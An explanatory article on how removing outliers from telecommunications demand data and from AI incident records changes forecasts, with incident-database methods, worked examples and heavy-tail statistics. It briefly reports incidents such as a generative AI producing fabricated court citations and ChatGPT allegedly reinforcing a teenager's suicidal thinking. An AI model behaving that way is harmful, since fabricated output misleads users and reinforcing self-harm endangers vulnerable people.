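# Removing outliers from telecommunications demand data and from AI incident data: when it makes forecasts of harm misleading

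## What are outliers, demand data and AI incident records?

An outlier is a data point that lies far from the pattern of the rest, judged by a stated rule. Forecasters often remove outliers from historical data, or replace them with more ordinary values, before fitting a model. This is called scrubbing. It is routine in telecommunications, where operators forecast demand to decide how much equipment to buy and where to install it. Forecasters there treat the events behind unusual values as unlikely to recur.

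AI incident records, a newer kind of data, describe events in which an AI system led to harm. Some people now use them for forecasting too. Monthly plots of incident records and telecommunications demand can look much alike, but an extreme value means something different in each, so a forecaster who deletes it loses different information.

### Demand series

A demand series holds one number for each period, always in the same unit. A typical example is circuits in service, the number of lines or channels that an operator has working for its customers at the end of a month. Suppose a small operator records 10,000 circuits in January and about 100 more each month after that, except in June, when temporary lines for a sports tournament raise the figure to 12,900. In July the figure returns to its earlier trend, at 10,600. A forecaster who scrubs this series replaces the June figure with 10,500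 and fits the model to the result.

The June value is 23% above the trend, which is large only compared with the rest of its series. The number of customers and the installed equipment limit how far any month can be from the trend. The operator's own systems record every circuit, so a high value is due to high demand or a clerical error, and the operator seldom has to revise last year's figures.

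### What an incident record contains

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of such events. Each entry has a number, title, date and short summary, names the developer, deployer and harmed parties, and links to the news reports behind it. Incident 1145, listed on the database's *Large language model developers* page, concerns two American lawyers who reportedly used generative AI to draft a court brief in February 2025. The brief contained nearly 30 defective or fabricated citations, and the judge fined each lawyer $3,000. The entry is based on 26 reports.

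Severity is the size of the harm done by one incident, measured in deaths, in money or on a rating scale. A forecaster often has to work out severity from the incident's summary, or rely on a rating that somebody added afterwards.

Databases differ on what counts as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives that database's working definition, which covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Near harm includes cases such as Uber's autonomous cars running red lights, where luck or circumstance prevented an injury. These cases increase the number of recorded incidents without increasing the total harm.

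It can also be hard to tell where one incident stops and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Editors could record the whole affair as one incident or each family's case separately. The harm is the same either way, but a single entry would be much larger than the others and any outlier rule would probably flag it, while several hundred separate entries might each look ordinary. The choice of unit therefore affects which incidents count as outliers, a problem that hardly arises with circuits in service.

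### Three databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide whether it becomes a new incident, is added to an existing one or is rejected. One person does much of the work. In July 2026 the database credited its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named individual. The database held a little over 750 incidents in 2024. By 27 November 2026 its incident numbers had reached at least 1836, which gives a rough idea of its size but is not an official total.

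The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead of editors. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, they come about as follows:

1. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
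2. A small language model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and the other fields, severity among them, from three of the articles.
5. Software compares the new summary with existing ones and merges entries that seem to describe the same thing.

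On the same methodology page, the OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, so the daily number is uncertain.

The OECD's collection and the AI Incident Database differ in size partly because the OECD also counts hazards. For the OECD, an incident involves actual harm, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The entries dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could destroy up to $500 trillion in asset values. A forecaster who extracted sums of money from the summaries without checking the labels would count this hypothetical loss as real, creating an outlier larger than all the real losses in the collection combined.

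The third database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database and doesn't collect its own. It covered 1,600 incidents as of mid-November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The company Arcola AI runs the language-model pipeline that sorts each incident by cause and type of risk and rates its severity. Researchers can use the severity ratings to study how harm varies across the AI Incident Database without reading every entry.

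Severity ratings of AI incidents need careful interpretation. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, set out a scale with ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, but did not claim that the same rating was equivalent across categories. His spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Human raters do not agree closely with each other either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on all ten categories. Their agreement was 0.31 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

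A severity rating also doesn't measure the amount of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative groups incidents rated 4 or higher as "severe or catastrophic", but one incident in that group could hurt many times more people than another. Averaging the ratings therefore doesn't give an estimate of expected deaths or losses.

### What a forecast may aim at

Anyone forecasting AI harm from these records has to choose which quantity to forecast. The simplest is the incident count, the number of incidents recorded in a period, regardless of severity.

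The harm rate is the expected harm per period or per unit of exposure, and it equals incident frequency multiplied by average severity. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, such as miles driven or queries answered. Incident records do not include exposure, so a forecaster must find it elsewhere. The OECD plots its incidents as a percentage of all AI events in the news, but this measures incidents relative to press coverage, which may not change in proportion to use.

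A forecast may also estimate the probability of a very large event, such as one that costs more than a chosen sum or kills more than a chosen number of people. Insurers and emergency planners often care more about this probability than about the average.

Deleting one record affects these quantities very differently. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot answered five million queries in a year and caused ten recorded incidents, with losses in thousands of dollars of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 13, 16, 20 and 910. This spread is realistic, since the incident titles for May to July 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) include scams that cost one victim about $2,000, another $14,000 and a third nearly $1 million.

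| | All ten incidents | Without the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Incident count | 10 | 9 |
| Total loss | $1,000,000 | $90,000 |
| Average severity | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm rate per million queries | $200,000 | $18,000 |
| Incidents above $500,000 | 1 in 10 | 0 in 9 |

Removing the $910,000 loss lowers the number of incidents by a tenth and the average harm by nine tenths. This has little effect on a forecast of next year's number of incidents, but it makes a forecast of the harm rate badly misleading unless there is good reason to think that no similar loss can happen again. It also lowers the estimated probability of a loss above $500,000 from 10% to zero. The 10% was already a poor estimate, since one case in ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share between about 0.3% and 45%. Zero is a worse estimate because it treats a poorly measured risk as nonexistent.

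Whether the $910,000 incident counts as an outlier depends on the rule. A common rule, proposed by the statistician John Tukey, measures the width of the range that holds the middle half of the data and flags any value more than one and a half times that width above the top of the range. Here the middle half runs from $5,000 to $16,000, so the cut-off is $32,500 and the rule flags only the largest loss. Another popular rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. It can never flag anything in a sample of ten, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation, and no value among ten can lie more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. Two analysts who each removed the values flagged by one of these rules could therefore report average harms that differ by a factor of ten.

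### Unusual periods and unusual events

Each data point in a demand series represents a period, so removing an outlier can only mean changing the value for a period. In AI incident data, an outlier can be either a period or a single event. A forecaster may smooth out a month with far more entries than its neighbours, or delete an incident with far greater harm than the others. The two need not coincide, since an unusually harmful incident can occur in a month with a typical number of entries.

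The AI Incident Database's additions for mid-2026 contain an example of each. Atherton reported 148 new incident numbers for May to July, up from 101 in his roundup of November 2025, 108 in February 2026 and 109 in May 2026. A chart of additions would show a jump of about a third. At least fifteen of the 148 concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, mostly about politicians and elections. Atherton had noticed reports of such material around the country's election and worked backwards through the local press. He warned against reading clusters like this as a measure of how often harm occurred, because they partly reflect what he was researching at the time.

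How clustered the incidents look also depends on which date is used. All fifteen were entered in the same three-month batch, but eight occurred in May 2026 and the other seven between August 2025 and April 2026. Late additions like these change the counts for earlier periods, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database's counts for earlier years continue to change.

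The same batch contains Incident 1492, a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026 that reportedly involved a targeting system said to use AI. In a count, the strike is one of 148 entries and has the same weight as a fake video of a Kosovan politician.

Two forecasters could treat this batch differently and both truthfully write "outliers removed" in a methods note. One models additions per quarter, judges the latest quarter abnormal and replaces it with an average of the earlier ones. That removes the effect of the Kosovo research but hardly changes how the school strike is treated, because the strike barely affects a count. The other models deaths per incident and deletes extreme values. That keeps all the Kosovo entries but removes the strike if its death toll is far above the rest.

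A single event can also look like an unusual period if the forecaster counts news reports instead of incidents. The AI Incident Database includes the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account over violent chats but did not alert the police before the attack. The entry has 45 reports, while many others have between one and six, so this one case would sharply raise a monthly count of reports. The number of reports also doesn't measure severity. The case of the lawyers' $3,000 fines drew 26 reports, while the database's editors had linked six to the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, whose parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking.

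## Why do telecommunications forecasters remove outliers, and does it improve their forecasts?

The usual explanation of why telecommunications forecasters remove outliers goes back to lecture notes that I. G. Kennedy wrote at the University of the Witwatersrand in 2003. The explanation is that outliers come from anomalous, often unique events that are unlikely to recur, so removing the outliers makes the forecast more accurate. Tests on telecommunications data only partly support the claim about accuracy. Limiting the influence of outliers on a model usually reduces its errors, but few of the tests compare the same forecast made with and without outliers.

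Lecture notes are weak support for such a common practice, and official guidance from 1988 is milder. It came from the CCITT, the committee that then set telephone standards for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The CCITT's *Models for forecasting international traffic* says that one advantage of econometric models, which relate traffic to causes such as prices and trade, is that "outliers in the historical data are easily eliminated or their influence properly weighted". Weighting an outlier means keeping it but letting it affect the model less. The committee thus allowed either treatment, and in that passage it did not assume that the events behind the outliers were unique.

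"Unlikely to recur" can also mean either unlikely to happen again at the same time or unlikely to happen again at all. Assembled's *How to Remove Outliers in Your Forecasting Model*, a page from a company that sells forecasting software to call centres, argues that a product recall will almost certainly not fall on the same day next year, and that a website will not fail during the same hours as last month. This is true, but websites do fail again at other times. Last year's outage is no guide to the same day this year, so a manager who forecasts calls for each separate day can leave it out. But a manager who forecasts the total for the year should expect some outages, and will underestimate the total if the history contains none.

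### From an unusual value to a fitted model

A forecaster first has to flag the unusual values. Tukey's rule works poorly on the raw numbers of a growing series, because it can flag the latest months just for being the highest and miss a large error in the middle that lies within the overall range. It makes more sense to apply the rule to the monthly changes or to the gaps between the data and a fitted trend.

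Forecasters next look for the cause of an outlier. Azrak, Mélard and Njimi explain in *Forecasting in the analysis of mobile telecommunication data* why they can often find one in a mobile network. The equipment that counts traffic has less backup than the equipment that carries it, so it fails more often. A failure produces either a figure that is too low or a zero that gives no information about demand. Failures matter most at weekends, when fewer maintenance staff are at work.

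A lasting change needs different treatment. If a large customer leaves for good, the first low month may look like an outlier, but the earlier months have become a poor guide to future demand. The CCITT warned that the effects of such a break can spread over a transitional period, which makes the break hard to recognise at first.

Once forecasters have found an outlier's cause, or given up looking for one, they decide how to treat the value. Deleting it leaves a gap, which many time-series methods cannot handle, so forecasters more often replace it with a typical value. They can also keep it and either add a term to the model for the unusual event or fit the model in a way that extreme values hardly affect. They then fit the final model and check its errors, which may reveal further outliers.

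The position of the unusual month matters a good deal. The small operator's circuits grew by 100 a month until the tournament raised June to 12,900. A simple forecast made at the end of June starts from the latest value and adds the average monthly change for each month ahead. The five changes are 100, 100, 100, 100 and 2,500, with a mean of 580, so the forecast for December is 12,900 + 6 × 580 = 16,380. If the old trend continues, the true figure will be 11,100. Using the median change, 100, lowers the forecast to 13,500, which is still too high because it starts from the tournament month. Replacing the June value with 10,500, where the old trend would have put it, gives 11,100.

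A forecast made a month later avoids this problem because July's fall of 2,300 offsets June's rise. The mean change is 100 again, and the forecast starts from an ordinary 10,600. Scrubbing is therefore most useful when the unusual value is recent. Madden and Coble-Neal (2005) saw this in real data in *Forecasting international bandwidth capability*, where one method's worst failures were closely related to outliers near the end of the period it was fitted to.

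### The evidence from 261 series of telephone circuits

The most useful test covers 261 monthly series from a single US state. Each series gives the number of circuits of one type in service in one locality over 71 months. Fildes, Hibon, Makridakis and Meade compared forecasting methods on these series in 1998, and Gardner and Diaz-Saiz repeated and extended the comparison in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data* (2008). Both teams forecast up to 18 months ahead from months 23, 31, 38, 45 and 53, and averaged the errors as percentages of the true values.

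Nearly every series has outliers, but about two thirds of the series are fairly easy to forecast because they decline steadily. About a quarter rise at first and then abruptly turn downwards, and the remaining 25 or so series have jumps and other breaks.

Most of the methods that Gardner and Diaz-Saiz tested are forms of exponential smoothing, which gives recent observations more weight than old ones. Holt's method updates both the level and the slope of the series, then forecasts along a straight line. The damped trend method does the same but gradually flattens the line. Smoothing with drift updates the level but keeps the slope fixed. The Theta method is a version of smoothing with drift in which the slope is half that of a straight line fitted to the data.

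Gardner and Diaz-Saiz made two changes to the way they fitted these methods. The first was trimming, which here meant removing data from an earlier trend rather than removing outliers. They compared the slope of the first 12 months with that of the next 11, and if it changed from positive to negative, they discarded everything before the peak. In one series they discarded more than a year of steady growth because the trend had ended, although the months themselves were quite ordinary.

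The second change did deal with outliers. Forecasters usually choose a model's settings to minimise the sum of its squared errors. If the model misses an ordinary month by 50 circuits and the tournament month by 2,400, the second error is 48 times as large, but its square is 2,304 times as large. Fitting the model this way will therefore make it less accurate in many ordinary months to bring it closer to the unusual one. Minimising the absolute errors instead keeps the ratio at 48 without removing any data points.

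Average percentage errors over all horizons from 1 to 18 months were as follows.

| Method | All data, squared errors | Trimmed data, squared errors | Trimmed data, absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 7.82 | 7.24 | 6.84 |
| Holt's method | 8.10 | 7.92 | 7.37 |
| Smoothing with drift | 7.37 | 7.10 | 6.23 |
| Theta method | 8.47 | 7.60 | 7.57 |

The difference between the last two columns is the gain from handling outliers. For smoothing with drift, it is 0.87 percentage points, about an eighth of the error. The Theta method gained almost nothing, probably because its slope comes from an ordinary least-squares line regardless of which errors the forecaster minimises afterwards. Consistent with this explanation, Gardner and Diaz-Saiz observed that minimising absolute errors consistently gave better estimates of the slope in smoothing with drift.

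The robust trend method, which Grambsch and Stahel designed for this kind of data in 1990, had the lowest average error, 6.19. It starts from the latest value and adds the median monthly change, with some further adjustments. The median is called robust because a few extreme values can move it only slightly. Smoothing with drift was almost as accurate, partly because the two methods are often nearly the same. In about 40% of cases, the best smoothing setting made the level equal to the latest observation, so the forecast was that observation plus a fixed change per month.

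So the two best methods on these series both keep the outliers in the data but stop a few odd months from changing the slope. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz did not test whether deleting those months would have worked as well. The table also doesn't fully isolate the effect of absolute errors, because they reported results with absolute errors only for trimmed data.

Gardner and Diaz-Saiz reduced forecast error more by searching carefully for the best settings than by trimming or using absolute errors. In the 1998 study, the damped trend had an average error of 9.72%. Their more careful search lowered it by 1.9 points, to 7.82%, with the same data and the same squared errors.

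### Other telecommunications data

Results elsewhere are less consistent. Madden and Tan (2007), in *Forecasting telecommunications data with linear models*, tested similar methods on 149 series from a well-known forecasting competition, and the robust trend did much worse than Holt's method. One month ahead, its average error on the 29 monthly series was 13.6%, against 1.2% for Holt's method. Nearly all the series contained only one outlier by Madden and Tan's rule, so a robust method could offer little benefit, but this can hardly explain so large a gap. Repeating the latest value gave an error of 1.3%, and adding a median monthly change to that value should not make the error ten times larger on series that move slowly. Their implementation of the method may partly explain the result.

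Madden and Coble-Neal removed outliers before fitting one of their forecasting methods, the filtered trend. They studied 58 daily series of an index of internet traffic conditions, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops sharply during heavy congestion. The filtered trend removes the values flagged by a version of Tukey's rule, then fits a straight line to the rest. Over horizons of 1 to 60 days, its average error was 8%, compared with 28% for the robust trend and 94% or more for the other methods. But it beat a forecast of no change only about half the time. Madden and Coble-Neal did not test a straight line fitted with the outliers included, so the low error may be due more to the line than to the filtering. The series had almost no trend, and few methods forecast such data better than a nearly flat line.

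Their scoring also favoured methods that ignore extremes. Before measuring the errors, they replaced 24 zero readings with medians and left the prediction of zeros to a separate study. They acknowledged that how to treat spikes depends on the purpose of the forecast, because one user may regard them as atypical while another may need to model them as rare but important.

In *Enhancing the performance of time series models through Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, Muguerza (2025) predicted how many customers to refer each day from a call centre at the Portuguese operator NOS to a team that handles repeated complaints. Removing outliers reduced the average error from 6.89% to about 6.63%, while a robust fitting method increased it. The reduction is too small to trust, because the data covered only 88 weekdays and Muguerza chose the settings on the same 39 days she used for scoring. The 6.89%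 also came from a model whose extreme values had already been capped.

That project's definition of an outlier was also questionable. Many of the values that the team and NOS treated as outliers were Monday spikes, which look more like a weekly pattern than a series of unique events. The team left the last day, which had the largest spike, out of the scoring, but recognised that the spike might reflect a change in customers' behaviour. If it did, the test excluded the one day on which a model that ignored extremes would have failed badly.

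### Intervention analysis

A forecaster who knows when something unusual happened can put the event into the model. Clark, Redfern and colleagues (1992) trace this technique, intervention analysis, to a 1975 paper by the statisticians Box and Tiao, who used it to estimate how petrol legislation affected air pollution. In its simplest form the model is

y(t) = n(t) + ω × I(t)

where y(t) is the recorded value, n(t) is what the series would have been without the event, and I(t) is 1 on the day of the event and 0 on every other day. The forecaster estimates ω, the size of the effect, together with the rest of the model. For a permanent change, I(t) stays at 1 from that day onwards.

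Azrak and colleagues applied the method to 185 days of traffic in one cell of a mobile network, from September 2000 to March 2001. The original file contained zeros for seven days with missing figures. They fitted the models to the first 171 days and kept the last two weeks to check the forecasts.

With the zeros left in, the model's forecasts barely showed that traffic fell every Sunday, because the zeros hid the pattern. The unexplained daily variation was typically 88, on traffic that was usually around 400 minutes a day. Adding one term for each missing day, and two more for days in January whose values were much too low, reduced the unexplained variation to 29. Over the final two weeks the forecasts were wrong by about 15 minutes a day on average, and all fourteen observations lay within the 95% forecast intervals. An automatic version of the procedure produced nearly the same model.

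Each added term also gives an estimate of the missing traffic. On 17 January, for instance, recorded traffic was about 349 minutes below the model's expected value, with a 95% interval from 298 to 401.

This is strong evidence that forecasters should not treat a broken counter as a day without calls. It is weaker evidence about how to treat rare but real demand, because Azrak and colleagues compared their model only with one that contained known errors, and only for a single cell. They left unchanged three other fairly large deviations that remained after the final fit, noting that the dates were not holidays.

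A term that applies to one day affects the rest of the model in almost the same way as treating that day as missing, but it also keeps a record of the event's size. If the tournament returns to the small operator's town next June, the forecaster can set I(t) to 1 for that month and add about 2,400 circuits. A forecaster who had replaced the June figure and discarded the original would have to estimate the tournament's effect from scratch.

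### Why the rule suits demand forecasts

Ignoring a rare event adds little error to a forecast of ordinary monthly demand. If the small operator predicts 10,500 circuits for a June that needs 12,900, the forecast is about 19% too low. If the other eleven months are accurate, this adds about 1.6 percentage points to the average error for the year. But a model fitted to data that include the uncorrected June value can be wrong in every month that follows, as with the December forecast of 16,380.

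Removing the tournament hardly changes the total either. The monthly counts of circuits in service add up to 129,000 over the twelve months, and the tournament accounts for 2,400 of that, or 1.9%. In the chatbot example, the largest loss made up 91% of total losses.

Operators are also well placed to judge whether an event is likely to return, because they know when they ran a promotion, when a storm cut the lines and when a counter stopped working. If they misjudge, they will usually see it in the next few months of data and can revise the forecast before spending much on equipment.

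### Planning for the busiest days

Even within telecommunications, removing outliers does not work when engineers are deciding how many circuits to install, which they call dimensioning. A network sized for average traffic will fail on its busiest days, so engineers need the high values that disturb a trend.

The 1988 edition of CCITT's *Traffic intensity measurement principles* bases dimensioning on traffic in the busy hour, measured in erlangs (the average number of calls in progress at once). It defines two levels of load for a group of circuits. Normal load is the mean of the 30 highest working days in a twelve-month period, and customers should receive the service they expect at this level. High load is the mean of the five highest days. Service may then be worse, but the network must still work well enough to keep repeated call attempts from spreading the congestion. The ITU replaced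 this edition in 1998 and still describes normal and high load as the basis for dimensioning.

Engineers can underestimate peak traffic if they measure it in the wrong weeks. The CCITT cited a study of 2,728 circuit groups in a large city, in which engineers measured traffic during the two weeks that had been busiest the year before. On average, they underestimated traffic in the actual busiest two weeks by 7.6%, and by 13.7% for the smallest groups. To be 90% confident of covering the true peak, they would have had to raise their figures by about 14% for large groups and 31% for small ones.

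When an operator measures only some days, the CCITT's method estimates the peaks from the mean and standard deviation of the sample. In its worked example, 50 days of measurements have a mean of 20.11 erlangs and a standard deviation of 3.37. The high load is 20.11 + 2.3 × 3.37 = 27.9 erlangs, slightly above the load measured on any of the 50 days. Tukey's rule flags none of these days as outliers. But if a forecaster trimmed the highest tenth of them anyway, the same formula would give only 25.6 erlangs, which is about the normal load in the full data. The operator would then build only enough capacity for the normal load while believing it had allowed for the high load.

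The multiplier of 2.3 comes from the normal distribution, in which the busiest days of a year lie at a predictable distance above the average. This is a reasonable approximation for telephone traffic. In the CCITT's rough guide for a healthy network, high load for a group of circuits is only 1.2 times normal load. The formula would be useless for a quantity whose largest values could be hundreds of times the typical one.

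Even when planning for peaks, engineers do not rely on a single day. Virtamo's *Teletraffic theory / Traffic* describes the planning load as an attempt to represent the peak while averaging out singular peaks. The CCITT went further and excluded "recurring exceptional days" such as Christmas and Mother's Day from dimensioning.

Days such as Christmas return every year, so the usual reason for removing outliers cannot apply to them. They were probably left out of calculations of how much to build because few operators would want to pay for circuits that stand idle on all but two or three days a year. The CCITT still told operators to collect the data for those days and use them in network management, which means controlling traffic when the network is overloaded.

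## How much expected harm disappears when the largest events are removed?

The share of expected harm that disappears depends on how much severity varies between incidents. If severities follow a symmetric bell curve, removing outliers hardly changes the average. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are common enough to account for much of the total harm, and a routine outlier rule can remove more than two thirds of the expected harm.

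The ten chatbot losses showed this for a single invented year. With a full probability distribution, we can calculate the average over every year that could have occurred. The example used from here on assumes 100 independent incidents a year, with severities that follow a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve. The smallest possible severity is 1 unit of harm, and the tail index, α, is 1.2. These assumptions are illustrative and are not estimates of real AI harms.

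### One rule applied to three distributions

Tukey's rule, also called the box-plot rule, is based on the range between the lower and upper quartiles, which contains the middle half of the data. Its cut-off is 1.5 times the width of that range above the upper quartile. The full rule also flags values equally far below the lower quartile.

| Severity distribution | Upper cut-off | Values flagged | Share of the total they carry |
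|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7 standard deviations above the mean | 0.7%, half in each tail | Mean unchanged |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.03 | 4.8% | 19% |
| Pareto, minimum 1, α = 1.2 | 6.03 | 11.6% | 70% |

In a normal distribution, removing the values that the rule flags leaves the mean unchanged because the high and low ones balance each other. Removing only the high ones would lower the mean by just 0.01 standard deviations. In the CCITT's worked example of telephone traffic, that would be about 0.04 erlangs on a mean of 20.11.

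An exponential distribution has no low outliers to balance the high ones. Its quartiles are 0.29 and 1.39, so the cut-off is 3.03, and the probability of exceeding it is e^(−3.03), or 4.8%. The Pareto distribution has quartiles of 1.27 and 3.17, which give a cut-off of 6.03. Its mean is 6, so an incident only slightly more severe than average counts as an outlier.

All the flagged values came from the same process as the rest, and none is an error. In *A generalized boxplot*, Verardi (2014) describes the rule as suitable only for almost symmetric data. Hubert and Vandervieren also note, in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, that the rule often wrongly flags many points in skewed data as outliers.

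### Why the top incidents carry so much

In the Pareto distribution with minimum 1, the probability that an incident exceeds x units is x^(−α). The share of harm carried by the largest incidents follows in four steps:

1. The top fraction q of incidents starts at the severity x for which x^(−α) = q, so x = q^(−1/α).
2. The probability density at severity t is αt^(−α−1). Multiplying it by t and integrating from x upwards gives the contribution of the top incidents to the average: α/(α − 1) × x^(1−α).
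3. Setting x = 1 gives the average over all incidents, α/(α − 1), which is 6 when α is 1.2.
4. Dividing the second result by the third leaves x^(1−α). Substituting for x from the first step gives the share, q^(1−1/α).

The formula holds only when α is above 1, since otherwise the average is infinite. Newman derives the same result in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, using an exponent one larger than the tail index used here.

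When α is 1.2, the exponent 1 − 1/α is one sixth. The rule flags 11.6% of incidents, which account for 0.116^(1/6), or about 70%, of the expected harm. The expected harm from 100 incidents is 600 units, so deleting the flagged ones leaves about 181. If a forecaster instead multiplies the average severity of the remaining incidents, 2.05, by the original 100, the estimate is 205 units, which is still only about a third of the expected harm.

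The top 1% of incidents account for 46% of the harm. Their share would be 66% with a tail index of 1.1 and 10% with a tail index of 2, so a modest change in the tail index matters more than most choices about the outlier rule.

Some telecommunications data are heavy-tailed too. Newman's estimates imply a tail index of about 1.2 for the number of telephone calls individual customers receive. Removing outliers works for a monthly demand series partly because each monthly figure is a total across a great many customers.

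Outlier rules better suited to skewed data still flag the incidents that account for most of the harm. Some analysts take logarithms of the data before applying the box-plot rule. The logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential, so the rule then flags 4.8% of incidents, which account for 60% of the harm. The adjusted box plot raises the upper cut-off according to how skewed the middle of the data is. In the example, it would flag only about 3% of incidents, but these would account for more than half of the harm.

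### The chance of a very large incident

Removing outliers affects estimates of tail risk even more. In the example, the probability that an incident exceeds 100 units is 100^(−1.2), or 1 in 251. With 100 incidents a year, such an event occurs about once every two and a half years on average. Incidents above 100 units account for 40% of the expected harm.

Suppose a forecaster deletes the flagged incidents and fits an exponential distribution to the rest by matching their average of 2.05. The estimated probability that an incident exceeds 100 units is then e^(−100/2.05), or less than 1 in 10^21, which is effectively zero even though such incidents happen several times a decade.

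Some of this error comes from the exponential curve. Even if the curve were fitted to the full distribution, which has an average of 6, it would put the probability at only about 1 in 17 million. But the full data include several incidents much larger than an exponential curve predicts, so a forecaster would probably notice that the curve is wrong unless those incidents had been deleted.

A forecaster can choose the right type of curve and still underestimate harm. If the forecaster fits a Pareto distribution to the scrubbed data as though nothing were missing, the estimated tail index rises from 1.2 to about 1.67. The estimated chance of an incident above 100 units falls to about 1 in 2,200, and the expected annual harm falls to about 249 units.

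### Records that never contained the largest events

A forecaster who keeps every incident avoids these errors but can still underestimate the harm. The probability that a complete one-year record of 100 incidents contains none above 100 units is (1 − 1/251)^100, or 67%.

The total harm in those records averages 363 units, compared with about 1,084 in the other third and 600 across all records. So the sample average is correct over many repetitions, but a forecaster with only one record will probably get a figure that is too low.

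In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) simulated samples of 1,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution with a tail index of 1.25. The sample mean was below the true mean about 80% of the time. The rare samples that contained an enormous value had means high enough to offset this shortfall.

Taleb also calculates how much of the true mean comes from values larger than the largest one in the sample. For a Pareto distribution and a sample of n values, the average share is approximately

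Γ(2 − 1/α) × n^(1/α − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard mathematical function that equals about 0.93 here. With 100 incidents and a tail index of 1.2, the share is 43%. On average, then, about 258 of the 600 units of expected annual harm come from incidents larger than any in the record.

This share falls slowly as more data are collected. It is still 29% with 1,000 incidents and 20% with 10,000, which would take a century to collect at 100 a year. In a normal distribution, by contrast, values above the largest of 100 observations contribute only 0.025 standard deviations to the mean, a quarter of its standard error.

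For any continuous distribution, whether normal or heavy-tailed, the probability that the next value exceeds all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), so after 100 incidents it is 1 in 101. But in a normal distribution the new record is usually only slightly higher than the old one, whereas in a heavy-tailed distribution it can be many times higher.

### The shadow mean

If much of the expected harm would come from events larger than any on record, a forecaster can try to estimate that harm from the shape of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) did this for deaths in war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They call the result the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

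Their data covered 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They rescaled each death toll to the world population of 2015. The estimated tail index was about 0.63, which would make the average number of deaths infinite. That is impossible, since no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set an upper limit, H, of 7.2 billion deaths, and proceeded as follows:

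1. They transformed each death toll Y into Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)), where L is the smallest conflict they wished to include. This hardly changes a toll far below H, but it stretches the scale near H so that Z has no upper limit.
2. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed values. Statisticians use this family of curves for values above a high threshold, because it approximates the upper tails of many different distributions.
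3. They converted the fitted curve back to the original scale and calculated its mean, which the limit H keeps finite.

For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as large. Across six thresholds from 50,000 to 1 million, the ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. Recalculating the shadow mean for the 145,000 threshold from the published parameters and formula gives about 31 million, which is somewhat lower but still 1.7 times the sample mean.

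Using the sample mean as a forecast means implicitly assuming that events larger than any on record add nothing to expected harm. The shadow mean is instead based on the explicit assumption that the curve fitted to recorded events continues beyond them. This assumption may be wrong, and the data can't confirm it or rule it out, since no conflict in the collection killed more than about 19% of the world's population.

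The estimate also depends on the upper limit, H. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean by about 9%, to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb regard this as too small to affect their conclusions, but the change would be larger if the limit were uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred. In the example, where the tail index is 1.2, raising the cap on each incident from 10,000 to 1 million units increases the average severity only from 5.2 to 5.7. With a tail index of 0.8, the same change increases it from 28 to 75.

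In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) compare their transformation with two other ways to impose a limit H. One cuts the curve off at H and spreads the lost probability over the lower values, and the other moves all the probability above H to H. They prefer a smooth transformation because an abrupt end to the curve makes risk estimates unstable. By their calculation, cutting the curve off also gives a higher mean than their method, especially when the tail index is below 1. They suggest using their method for a firm's operating losses, with the firm's market value as the limit. Cirillo and Taleb later applied it to deaths from pandemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020).

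Cirillo and Taleb also tested how missing conflicts would affect the war estimates. They created 100,000 samples by randomly removing up to 10% of the conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. In over 99% of the samples, the estimated tail index stayed below 1. It rose above 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the largest, such as the two world wars. Random gaps in the record therefore had little effect, but removing outliers removes the largest events, which the estimate depends on.

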